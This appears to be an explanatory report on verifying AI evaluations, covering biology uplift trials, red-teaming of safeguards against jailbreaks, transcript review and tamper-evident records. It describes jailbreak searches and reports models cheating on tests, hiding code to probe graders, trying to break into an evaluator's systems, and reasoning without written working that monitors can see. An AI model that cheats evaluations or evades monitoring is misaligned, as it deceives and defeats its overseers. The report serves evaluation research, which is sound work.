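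These trials take far fewer participant hours to repeat than Active Site's. The 28 people in the three new groups of the protocol trial had 448 working hours between them, less than 2% of the hours that Active Site scheduled. A government institute could run a trial with several times as many people. It would need the exact task, the grading rubric and the version of the model without safeguards, all of which Anthropic controls. Published reports also tend to omit details for security reasons. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that it is often unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

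### A cheaper version on computers

Researchers can avoid the laboratory by measuring how well novices answer biology questions with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with two sets of novices and eight benchmarks (standard sets of questions or computer tasks).

Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Because each person worked under both conditions, differences in ability between people largely cancelled out. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer computer tasks, typically one each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

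Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Multiples like this can be large when few people succeed without help. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives the accuracies as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the novices with AI got most of the answers wrong. The ratio of those two figures is about 3.4, so the 4.16 is probably a statistically adjusted estimate.

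Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts on four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI made novices as capable as experts working under the same conditions.

This kind of trial is much easier to repeat. The 47 technical participants would need at most about 600 hours in total, and the other ten would need two months of paid work. The checker doesn't need a laboratory or a biosafety committee. The checker might not need special versions of the models, because 89.6% of participants in the original study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, though newer safeguards may be stricter. The checker can also grade most of the answers automatically.

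Some of the obstacles from the laboratory trial remain. The study's models are ageing, and Claude Opus 4 became available only halfway through, although just 11% of participants used it. New participants will have more experience with AI. A checker would also need the owners of the private benchmarks to share them. Some questions from the public benchmarks are already online with their answers. A few participants found these, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early.

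Testing the model alone is even cheaper, and turns the trial into an ordinary question set. But the model's score can overstate what it adds to a novice's performance, even when all the work is on a computer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Participants sometimes failed to get the best answer out of a model, or didn't recognise it when they had it.

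The difference may be larger in the laboratory. Active Site chose its models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. One of them, o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. It still gave novices no clear advantage on the core workflow. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps with physical work. They note that experts write the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't know how to use, and that benchmarks don't test manual skill.

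*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The intervals fit that reading, since the one for the computer-based study begins at 2.63 and Active Site's pooled interval ends at 2.62. But one study measured accuracy on questions and the other measured success at laboratory tasks, with different participants and different amounts of time. The bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found also suggests that the physical work was only part of the difficulty. A better comparison would give the same novices both the questions and the laboratory tasks.

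Benchmarks were a better substitute for trials when models still did badly on them. A model that couldn't answer experts' questions was unlikely to make a novice much more capable, so a low score could help rule out a risk. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, and a high score doesn't show whether a model would make a novice much more capable. Epoch AI thinks physical trials are probably necessary to settle whether practical bottlenecks would stop an amateur who had AI's help.

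The co-author writing for METR suggests running benchmarks on every new model and a laboratory trial about twice a year to find out what the benchmark scores mean in practice. A developer might then release a model months before a trial shows that it needs stronger safeguards. The developer can still add them if it controls access to the model, but not if people have already downloaded the weights.

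## Expert red-teaming

In an uplift trial, the researchers set the tasks in advance, so a second team can at least give the same tasks to new people. Red-teamers choose each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one, so two teams with the same instructions may be doing quite different things within an hour.

Some red-teamers explore what a model can do, while others attack its safeguards, which include the refusals the developer trained into the model and the filters around it. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works across many different requests.

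### How an exercise proceeds

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's evaluation report on the models it released that July, describes how four private organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month before release:

1. OpenAI gave the testers access to a system that behaved like the product, and set the criteria for success. An attack had to produce prohibited output on several examples, judged against rubrics for hacking and biology.
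2. The testers searched for attacks, using both human experts and automated methods.
3. OpenAI tried the attacks they found on longer hacking tests, because an attack that lets the model finish a long job is more dangerous than one that produces a single bad answer.
4. OpenAI reproduced the attacks, changed the safeguards and tested again, while the search continued.

The testers could read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately how the filters had classified each message, whereas a real attacker can do neither. This access makes a search more thorough, so finding no flaws is stronger evidence than it would be from a team with an ordinary account. Such a team might also take much longer to find a flaw that these testers found, or miss it.

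OpenAI prefers testers who have worked with it over many launches because they build up knowledge of its models and safeguards. An outside checker who is new to the system lacks that knowledge and could miss a flaw that the regular testers would find in a day. OpenAI recommends that reports of safeguard tests state what kind of attacker the test represents, in addition to the set-up details that any rerun needs. A second team could match all of these and would still lack the first team's knowledge.

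### Replaying a finding

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking before the model's release in 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. The attack took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop.

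To replay this result, a checker would need the attack, OpenAI's queries, the rule for judging the answers, and the same version of the model and its safeguards. The checker would not need to be an expert red-teamer, because the hard part was finding the attack. UK AISI and OpenAI can't give a working attack to everyone, so only they and a few trusted outsiders could replay it.

A failed attempt during a replay wouldn't necessarily refute the claim, because the model's answers vary. An attack that works 95% of the time on each of 20 queries would work on all 20 in only about 36% of replays (0.95²⁰). The checker should therefore try each query several times.

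The replay could show that the attack worked, but not that an expert needed six hours to find it.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. Outsiders therefore have the institute's finding that the earlier safeguards failed, but only OpenAI's account of the repair. Other external red-teamers had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity ones they had found. A checker with the list of attacks and access to the launch version could check this claim by replaying the attacks.

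Blocking a known attack may not stop a slightly different one. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

When a company fixes a flaw in its online service, most outsiders can no longer reproduce it, because they would need an archived copy of the old model, filters and settings. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep attacking the same version.

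### When a search finds nothing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. Two days after the release, Amazon gave US officials a report on a jailbreak it had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government imposed export controls the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

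Amazon's finding doesn't show that the bounty result was false. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak an edge case involving only routine defensive work. An attack can also be worth fixing without being universal. But nobody could have confirmed the bounty result by re-running an attack, because there was none to re-run. A second bounty would be a new search by other people, or by the same people with more experience. It could find a universal jailbreak even if the first report was honest. Finding nothing would increase confidence in the safeguards, but a third search might still succeed.

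At best, 1,000 hours of searching without finding a universal jailbreak means that searchers like these would probably need more than 334 hours on average to find one. If their chance of success were the same in every hour and they needed 334 hours on average, they would have only a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. We can infer little from this about a more skilled team, and the calculation overstates the evidence if many participants spent their time on the same well-known attacks.

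Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. A checker who had the technique could test this claim directly. The checker should also send the filter harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would also pass that test. The Decoder reports that the new filter flags more harmless coding requests than before.

A report that nobody found a serious flaw also depends on what counts as serious. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). OpenAI's first filter for GPT-5.6 required success on several examples. An attack that worked on 60% of requests could pass OpenAI's filter without being universal by FAR.AI's definition.

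Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak's score can fall over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability. It would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

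The system may change too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend stating the conditions under which those conclusions hold. For a red-team report, those conditions include the exact version of the safeguards tested.

### Are expert hours a repeatable measure?

A determined expert usually finds something, so how long the search took may be more informative than whether it succeeded. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some took much longer than others. It compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gives times for one model on two kinds of request.

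| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two systems | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Model in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often within hours |

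These figures don't form a single trend. UK AISI doesn't name the first two systems, which may come from different companies. It also found that safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than other safeguards. The model in Davies's talk would look 30 times harder to break if a report mentioned one kind of request rather than another.

Luck also matters when each figure comes from one search. Suppose again that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

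2/(1 + r).

A gap of at least twofold would then arise by chance 67% of the time, so the difference between five and seven hours is no evidence of a real change. A 40-fold gap would arise only about 5% of the time, so the change from 10 minutes to over seven hours is probably real, especially since the first attack used a publicly known weakness and the second had to be new.

Under the same assumption, reliably detecting a doubling of the average time would take more than 30 independent searches of each system, while four searches of each would be enough to detect a tenfold difference. The searchers would need similar skill and the same access. They would also have to be new to the system, because an expert who has already broken it can't search it again from scratch. The report should include searchers who gave up, since leaving them out would make the system look easier to break.

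Testers' experience can hide an improvement in the safeguards. OpenAI says its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, yet UK AISI still often needed only hours to get past them. The new safeguards may have stopped ordinary misuse without doing much against experts. But UK AISI had also learned from earlier tests and had extensive access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, which may have sped up its attacks. These explanations can't be told apart from the times alone.

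### Do different teams find the same flaws?

If several teams attack the same system separately and mostly find the same flaws, a checker has some reason to think that few are left. Many more probably remain if each team finds different ones. UK AISI and four private organisations took part in the GPT-5.6 exercise, but OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of flaws that more than one team found. A checker therefore can't use the published results to estimate how much a sixth team would have added.

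Even a count of the overlap would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI kept fixing flaws during the tests, and a team can't find a flaw that has already been removed. To measure the overlap properly, teams would have to test the same frozen version in parallel, which the organisers would have to plan in advance.

Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws, its 10 finds imply a total of

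12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

The teams found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 would remain.

Small numbers make this estimate imprecise. With an overlap of 3, the estimate would be 40, and with an overlap of 5 it would be 24. If there were 30 equally findable flaws and the teams worked independently, the overlap would be below 3 or above 5 about a quarter of the time.

Flaws are rarely equally easy to find, which usually makes the estimate too low because two teams can find the same easy flaws and miss most of the others. Suppose a system has 5 easy flaws, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 70 hard ones with a 10% chance each. On average, each team finds 4 easy flaws and 7 hard ones. The expected overlap is 5 × 0.8² + 70 × 0.1² = 3.9, mostly easy flaws. The formula then gives 11 × 11 / 3.9, or about 31 flaws, when the true number is 75.

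Teams are rarely independent either. They read the same research, try the same public attacks and may receive the same hints from the developer, all of which increase the overlap and lower the estimate. Dividing the work reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, they may find only one flaw in common, and the formula would then give an estimate of 120.

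It can also be unclear what to count. FAR.AI recombined a set of basic parts to find hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models it tested. Many of these may exploit the same weakness, so one repair might block them all. Two teams that grouped the same findings differently would get different totals.

### How far automation can replace the experts

A program can repeat a search in a way that people can't. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

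A checker with the same tools could repeat this test, including the part that found nothing, because the program keeps nothing from earlier searches unless someone saves it, and the checker can give it the same budget each time. But FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety" and that it deliberately held some attacks back. It also found that, for some models, an expert who refined the attacks could increase the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

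Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show why a clean automated result shouldn't be treated as general. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while UK AISI had found one in every round of its tests. The results are compatible because UK AISI had more access and tested earlier versions, and OpenAI had tried to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. But someone who saw only FAR.AI's result could have badly underestimated what experts could find.

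An automated test is easier to repeat if its attacks don't change during the test. A fixed list of attacks is much like an ordinary question set, with the same run-to-run variation. OpenAI reports that in its hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A checker with the same tests could rerun them on both models. These figures count only the models' own refusals, so other safeguards might have stopped some of the 41% of requests that Sol didn't refuse.

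Adaptive attacks change in response to the model's answers, so each run is a new search, although a program can do many runs. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three other models voting on whether each apparent success was real. The two models blocked nearly all the fixed attacks that disguised a request, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. A checker who reran only a fixed list would therefore miss the attacks most likely to work.

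Large automated searches are expensive. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at $1.50 per hour. It tested the best one on a hacking benchmark, where the model solved 83.0% of tasks with the attack and blocking turned off. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. An outsider could replay that attack for a tiny fraction of the cost of finding it. But the search and repairs did not make the system secure against experts, since UK AISI still expected more jailbreaks.

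Human testers also found more than a program did in OpenAI's tests of "dots", its always-on agents based on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used an automated attacker to write malicious emails and recorded no successes in 2,638 attempts. Each series of attempts built on earlier ones, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the result would suggest a true success rate below about 0.1%. The test also doesn't measure how the agents would handle attacks that the program couldn't invent.

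Human red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked users for confirmation. They tested calendars, shopping and business work as well as email, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI changed its policies and retested selected scenarios, but some known vulnerabilities remained. The attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and were often difficult to reproduce, so a checker may fail to replay a real finding. If an attack works one time in ten, a checker needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once.

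Automated attacks sometimes find flaws that human red-teamers miss. In over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, only one attack fully succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters. UK AISI then developed an automated method that defeated them. A developer who relied only on human testers would have been overconfident in the filters.

The evidence from 2026 supports using both, and OpenAI's outside testers already do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company retries jailbreaks from earlier tests on new models and also runs new automated searches. An outside checker could repeat both with the right access and enough computing power. But the old attacks become less informative over time, because a developer can train a model to resist them without making it much harder for an expert to find a new one.

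## Checking saved records instead of running the test again

If a rerun would cost too much, or the original model or participants are no longer available, a checker can examine the records of the first run. The quickest check is to recompute the total from the results for each question or task. This can reveal missing tasks, arithmetic mistakes and errors in the statistical analysis. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve used to calculate its time horizons. Outsiders can look for such mistakes in METR's public data and code. But recomputing the total doesn't show whether each task was correctly marked as a pass or fail.

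Re-scoring the saved answers checks whether each pass or fail was correct, and it can raise or lower a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scoring bug in HCAST, one source of METR's tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, an overly strict rule for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Re-scoring is usually much cheaper than a rerun, except where the grading itself is expensive. It misses problems that don't show in the final answer. For example, if an agent copied a correct solution from a website, re-scoring would still mark it as a pass.

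To find out how the agent got its answer, the checker has to read transcripts. A person can usually read only a sample, which is good enough for finding common problems but not rare ones. If 20 of 1,000 successful attempts involved reward hacking, a checker who read 50 at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one case, and would have to read about 140 for a 95% chance. The checker can improve the odds by starting with the attempts that affect the score most, such as successes on the longest tasks.

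A language model can search every transcript for a particular behavior. It can find rare cases that a sample would miss, but it also overlooks some and raises false alarms.

### How reliable are AI readers?

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, such as whether the agent cheated, and reading some transcripts to turn it into a precise rubric. The AI reader then applies the rubric, and people check its answers on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives a more detailed procedure.

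The researchers compared AI readers with people on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customers' requests under an airline's rules. The readers had to identify which of the 50 tasks were faulty, for example because the answer key broke the airline's own rules. The researchers judged the other readers against their own review, which found 25 faulty tasks.

| Reader | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, out of 25 |
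|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |
| A separate team at Amazon | 20 | 4 |

The AI readers missed very little but raised many false alarms, which would be a bigger problem if faults were rare. Suppose GPT-5 had the same error rates on 1,000 cases, 50 of them faulty. It would find 46 of the faulty cases but also flag 456 sound ones, so about one flag in 11 would be right, and people would have to check half the cases. Spotting an obvious act of cheating may be easier than judging whether a task is fair, so these rates won't apply to every search. Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either, since the two human teams disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks.

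Some AI readers have had much less testing. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test in which agents do AI research, used GPT-5 to check 46 runs for cheating and describes this reader as reliable. Its developers had tuned the reader's instructions on just six runs, altered to include subtle or obvious cheating. A reader that judged all six correctly could still miss nearly 40% of similar cases.

### What a complete record contains

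All these checks depend on what the evaluator saved. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. They couldn't work out which to cite. The reports used different harnesses, and the version label on one harness had since changed.

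They treat a result as the product of five things, and a checker needs a record of each.

| Part | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name, sampling settings, company serving it, date of the run | The company may have put a different model behind the same name |
| Harness | Version, full instructions to the model, list of tools | Two scores on the same test may come from different harnesses |
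| Environment | A digest of the software image the agent worked in | The same label may later point to different software |
| Stopping rule | Limits on steps, tokens and time | The checker can't tell whether the agent failed or ran out of budget |
| Grader | Version, and the rule for partial credit | A small change to the grader can shift the score |

A digest is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. It matches only the original file, whereas a label such as "latest" can later point to a different one.

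These settings would let a checker attempt a rerun. To let a checker verify the original result, the evaluator also has to save the full transcript of every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, and the final answer or files. Kirgis and colleagues add the grader's input, rubric and decision to this list.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how much of this kind of information they disclosed. Eight papers on agent tests averaged 0.38, and four on older question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or a digest of the environment. One person did all the scoring, and the papers introduced tests rather than new models, so the averages don't show how well developers document their current results. Better records needn't take much work, since the researchers made two open-source harnesses save the settings automatically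 by adding about 30 lines of code to each.

A shared format makes records from different evaluators easier to compare. One such format, Every Eval Ever, holds both total scores and results for individual questions, and files from common testing software, including the AI Security Institute's, can be converted to it. Reuel and colleagues used it in their survey of published results and found that 96.5% of combinations of model, test and scoring measure lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. They also traced each score to a specific measurement. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500, a smaller set, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Without that detail, a checker could recompute the wrong number.

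### What records have revealed

A record check can change a result a great deal. As OpenAI reported, discounting reward hacking cut METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. The records of GPT-5.6 Sol left more room for disagreement. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

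- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- about 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

Changing only the scoring rule shifts the result by a factor of about 24, and METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

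In 2025, CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, used an AI model to search its old transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported. On Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, GPT-5 used solutions it found online in three cases and o3 in one. On the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks CAISI examined, o3 twice looked up a later version of the software that already contained the fix. Another model, o4-mini, passed five tasks without a real repair, for example by disabling the failing check.

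Successful cheating on five of 498 tasks changes a score by only 1 percentage point, but on three of 40 tasks it could change the score by up to 7.5 points. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, though attempts were much more common. It warns that its search may have missed cases. Rerunning the tests might not have exposed the cheating, because an agent with the same internet access could find the same solutions again.

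Kapoor and colleagues used an AI reader to check 1,634 transcripts from three of HAL's tests and found further problems. In eight cases, agents had found the test's answers online. Others wrote plausible results directly into their programs instead of calculating them. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some of those failures may be weak evidence of its ability. In the airline test, some agents booked a flight with the wrong credit card. A pass-or-fail score counts that the same as a failure in which the agent declined to act.

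Kirgis and colleagues measured the share of τ-Bench tasks that each of 13 agents completed in all five tries. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the 25 faulty tasks. That is about 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so nearly all the consistent successes had been on sound tasks.

An older review by the UK's AISI covered 6,390 transcripts from models released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model refused to engage with the hacking tasks in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting a refusal as its answer. Its low score was therefore weak evidence of whether it could have solved those tasks.

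More recent models often try to cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined did so in some hacking tests. In one test that was impossible because of a set-up error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts as minimums because the AI it uses to read transcripts may miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results. It knows of no cheating in those results that went undetected, but it can't rule it out.

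Asking the models isn't a reliable alternative. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly reason without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only do this for problems that would take about 6 minutes.

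### Should every agent test include a record check?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a credible agent evaluation requires log analysis, their term for systematically examining these records. People who use scores to decide whether to release or deploy a system are assuming that the score reflects a real ability, that the ability carries over to practical work, and that the agent does the work safely. A pass or fail can't establish any of these, because a shortcut and a proper solution can produce the same result.

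Kirgis and colleagues argue that even with better tests, checking saved records would still be necessary, because test makers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. They also disagree that only the outcome matters, because a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut that worked on the test may not exist. A published solution to an old software problem, for example, won't help an agent with a new one.

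Another objection is that AI readers are expensive and make mistakes, so the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues think reading is easier than acting, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a good reader. They also expect reading to cost less. A reader can go through the finished transcript once, which for the 100-step agent described earlier would take about one fiftieth of the tokens the agent processed. The saving is smaller if the provider discounts repeated text or the checker has to revise the rubric several times.

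The argument is persuasive for agents with access to the internet or to the software that grades them. It is weaker for a multiple-choice test without tools, where there are fewer ways to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that log analysis is sufficient, and it can't replace a rerun for every purpose. If a developer got a high score through a lucky series of attempts, the transcripts will show real successes, so a checker can't tell from them that the score was lucky. Transcripts also can't show how well the model would have done with a better harness.

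### Records of trials and red-teaming

Saved records are especially useful for tests that involve people, since a rerun would need new participants or a new search. For an uplift trial, the developer could share anonymised data with one row per person. A checker could then recompute the success rates and see whether the conclusion depends on how the researchers handled dropouts. The data would still lack anything the researchers didn't collect, as in METR's second trial.

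Small trials are harder to anonymise. In a trial of 12 specialist biologists, each person's field and years of experience may be enough to identify them. The developer could give the full data to a trusted checker and publish only totals.

To re-score a laboratory trial, the checker needs evidence of the outcomes, such as photographs of cell cultures or instrument readings. A second judge can assess these without knowing which participants had AI. A photograph doesn't show who did the work, though, so the checker also needs reliable labels and timestamps.

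Participants' chat logs can help explain why people succeeded or failed. In the Active Site trial, for example, they included bad advice from the models. But the logs don't change how many people succeeded, and they leave out anything that happened outside the chat, such as a participant watching a video or asking another participant for help.

For red-teaming, a timestamped session log could help confirm UK AISI's figure of six hours for GPT-5.5, which replaying the attack can't do. Logs are even more useful when a search finds nothing, because there is no attack to replay. A checker could see whether the testers spent 1,000 hours on varied methods or kept trying the same few, and could look for successes that the original judges missed. The logs wouldn't show what a more skilled team might have found. Many logs contain working attacks, so the developer would have to restrict who can read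 them.

### What if the developer changes the records?

The main objection to checking records is that the developer usually controls them and could leave out bad runs or edit transcripts before sharing them. Technical methods can make this harder, but each still requires the checker to trust something.

The method that needs the fewest resources is to deposit hashes. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, like the digest described above. Changing even one character of a transcript gives a completely different hash, and with a secure hashing method nobody can feasibly make another file with the same hash. The developer hashes each transcript when the attempt ends and deposits the hash with an outside body. A checker who later receives the transcript can calculate its hash and compare the two. The outside body never has to see the transcript, which matters if it contains hazardous information.

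If the developer deposits a separate hash for every attempt, the checker can choose a random sample and ask to see only those transcripts. Hashing takes very little computing time compared with running a model. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the deposit. The developer could have written a false transcript and hashed that, or run the test ten times and deposited only the best run. Including each hash in the next record makes it harder to remove an attempt later, but doesn't expose one that the developer never recorded. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a more elaborate system, Agent Flight Recorder, which anchors an agent's audit trail to a blockchain.

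Secure hardware can also show which model took which test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The test works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the software inside it.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and test code.
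3. The environment runs the test and signs a second statement, called an attestation, which links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code.
4. The environment publishes the attestation in a public log.

The auditor never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions, which could reduce the risk that private question sets leak.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three question sets. Running it in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Most of this 48-fold difference came from using a general-purpose processor instead of a GPU, which raised the cost about 22-fold, and sealing the environment roughly doubled that. At the measured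 speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. The researchers expect GPUs with built-in support for sealed environments to reduce the extra cost to as little as fivefold, but they didn't test this.

Compression also lowered the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though part of the gap may come from other differences in the set-up. An attestation can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two perform equally well.

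Checkers still have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have found attacks on such systems. An attestation also doesn't show that the questions were good or that the grading was fair. The developer could test several versions of a model privately and attest only the best score. Customers can't be sure they are using the tested version unless their model also runs in a sealed environment. For an agent that browses the web, the hardware could record what a website returned but couldn't verify that it was true.

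A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets others check that a calculation was correct without seeing its secret inputs or trusting the hardware maker. A developer could publish a hash of its model and then prove that this model gave certain answers to certain questions, while keeping the weights secret. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower. If it were 100 times slower than their prototype, the 15-hour calculation would take about two months. The proof would not show whether the test was any good or whether the developer had hidden worse results.

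These methods can protect the record of a calculation, but much of an uplift trial happens at a laboratory bench. A developer could hash a photograph of a cell culture as soon as someone took it, but the hash wouldn't show who grew the cells or whether anyone helped.

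## Safeguards fixed before and during a test

An outside checker who doubts a score on a question set can run the set again, but nobody can fully recreate the conditions of a trial with novices or an expert search for jailbreaks. The people running these tests therefore have to plan beforehand how to collect the evidence a checker will need. For example, if nobody monitors the control group's devices during a novice trial, no later check can establish that the group avoided AI.

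### What each safeguard prevents

Pre-registration means filing a study's planned outcomes and analysis with a dated registry before anyone knows the results. It stops researchers from picking the most convenient outcome afterwards. If a trial measures five independent outcomes and AI affects none of them, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A developer may instead be tempted to emphasise the one outcome on which its model didn't help. A reader can spot either kind of selection by comparing the report with the dated plan.

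The plan should also fix when the trial ends. If researchers test for a difference after each fifth of the participants and stop as soon as they find one, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. A developer hoping for a reassuring result could stop while the groups are still too small to show a difference.

In blind judging, the judges don't know which group produced the work, so they can't favour one group in borderline cases. This matters most when experts mark written plans, as in developers' own uplift trials, and less when a machine counts cells.

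If an independent body runs the test, the developer can't quietly drop participants or coach them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, says in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that for an evaluator to be independent, AI companies should not own or govern it or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds. But the developer usually still chooses the evaluator. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations and on vendors the companies select.

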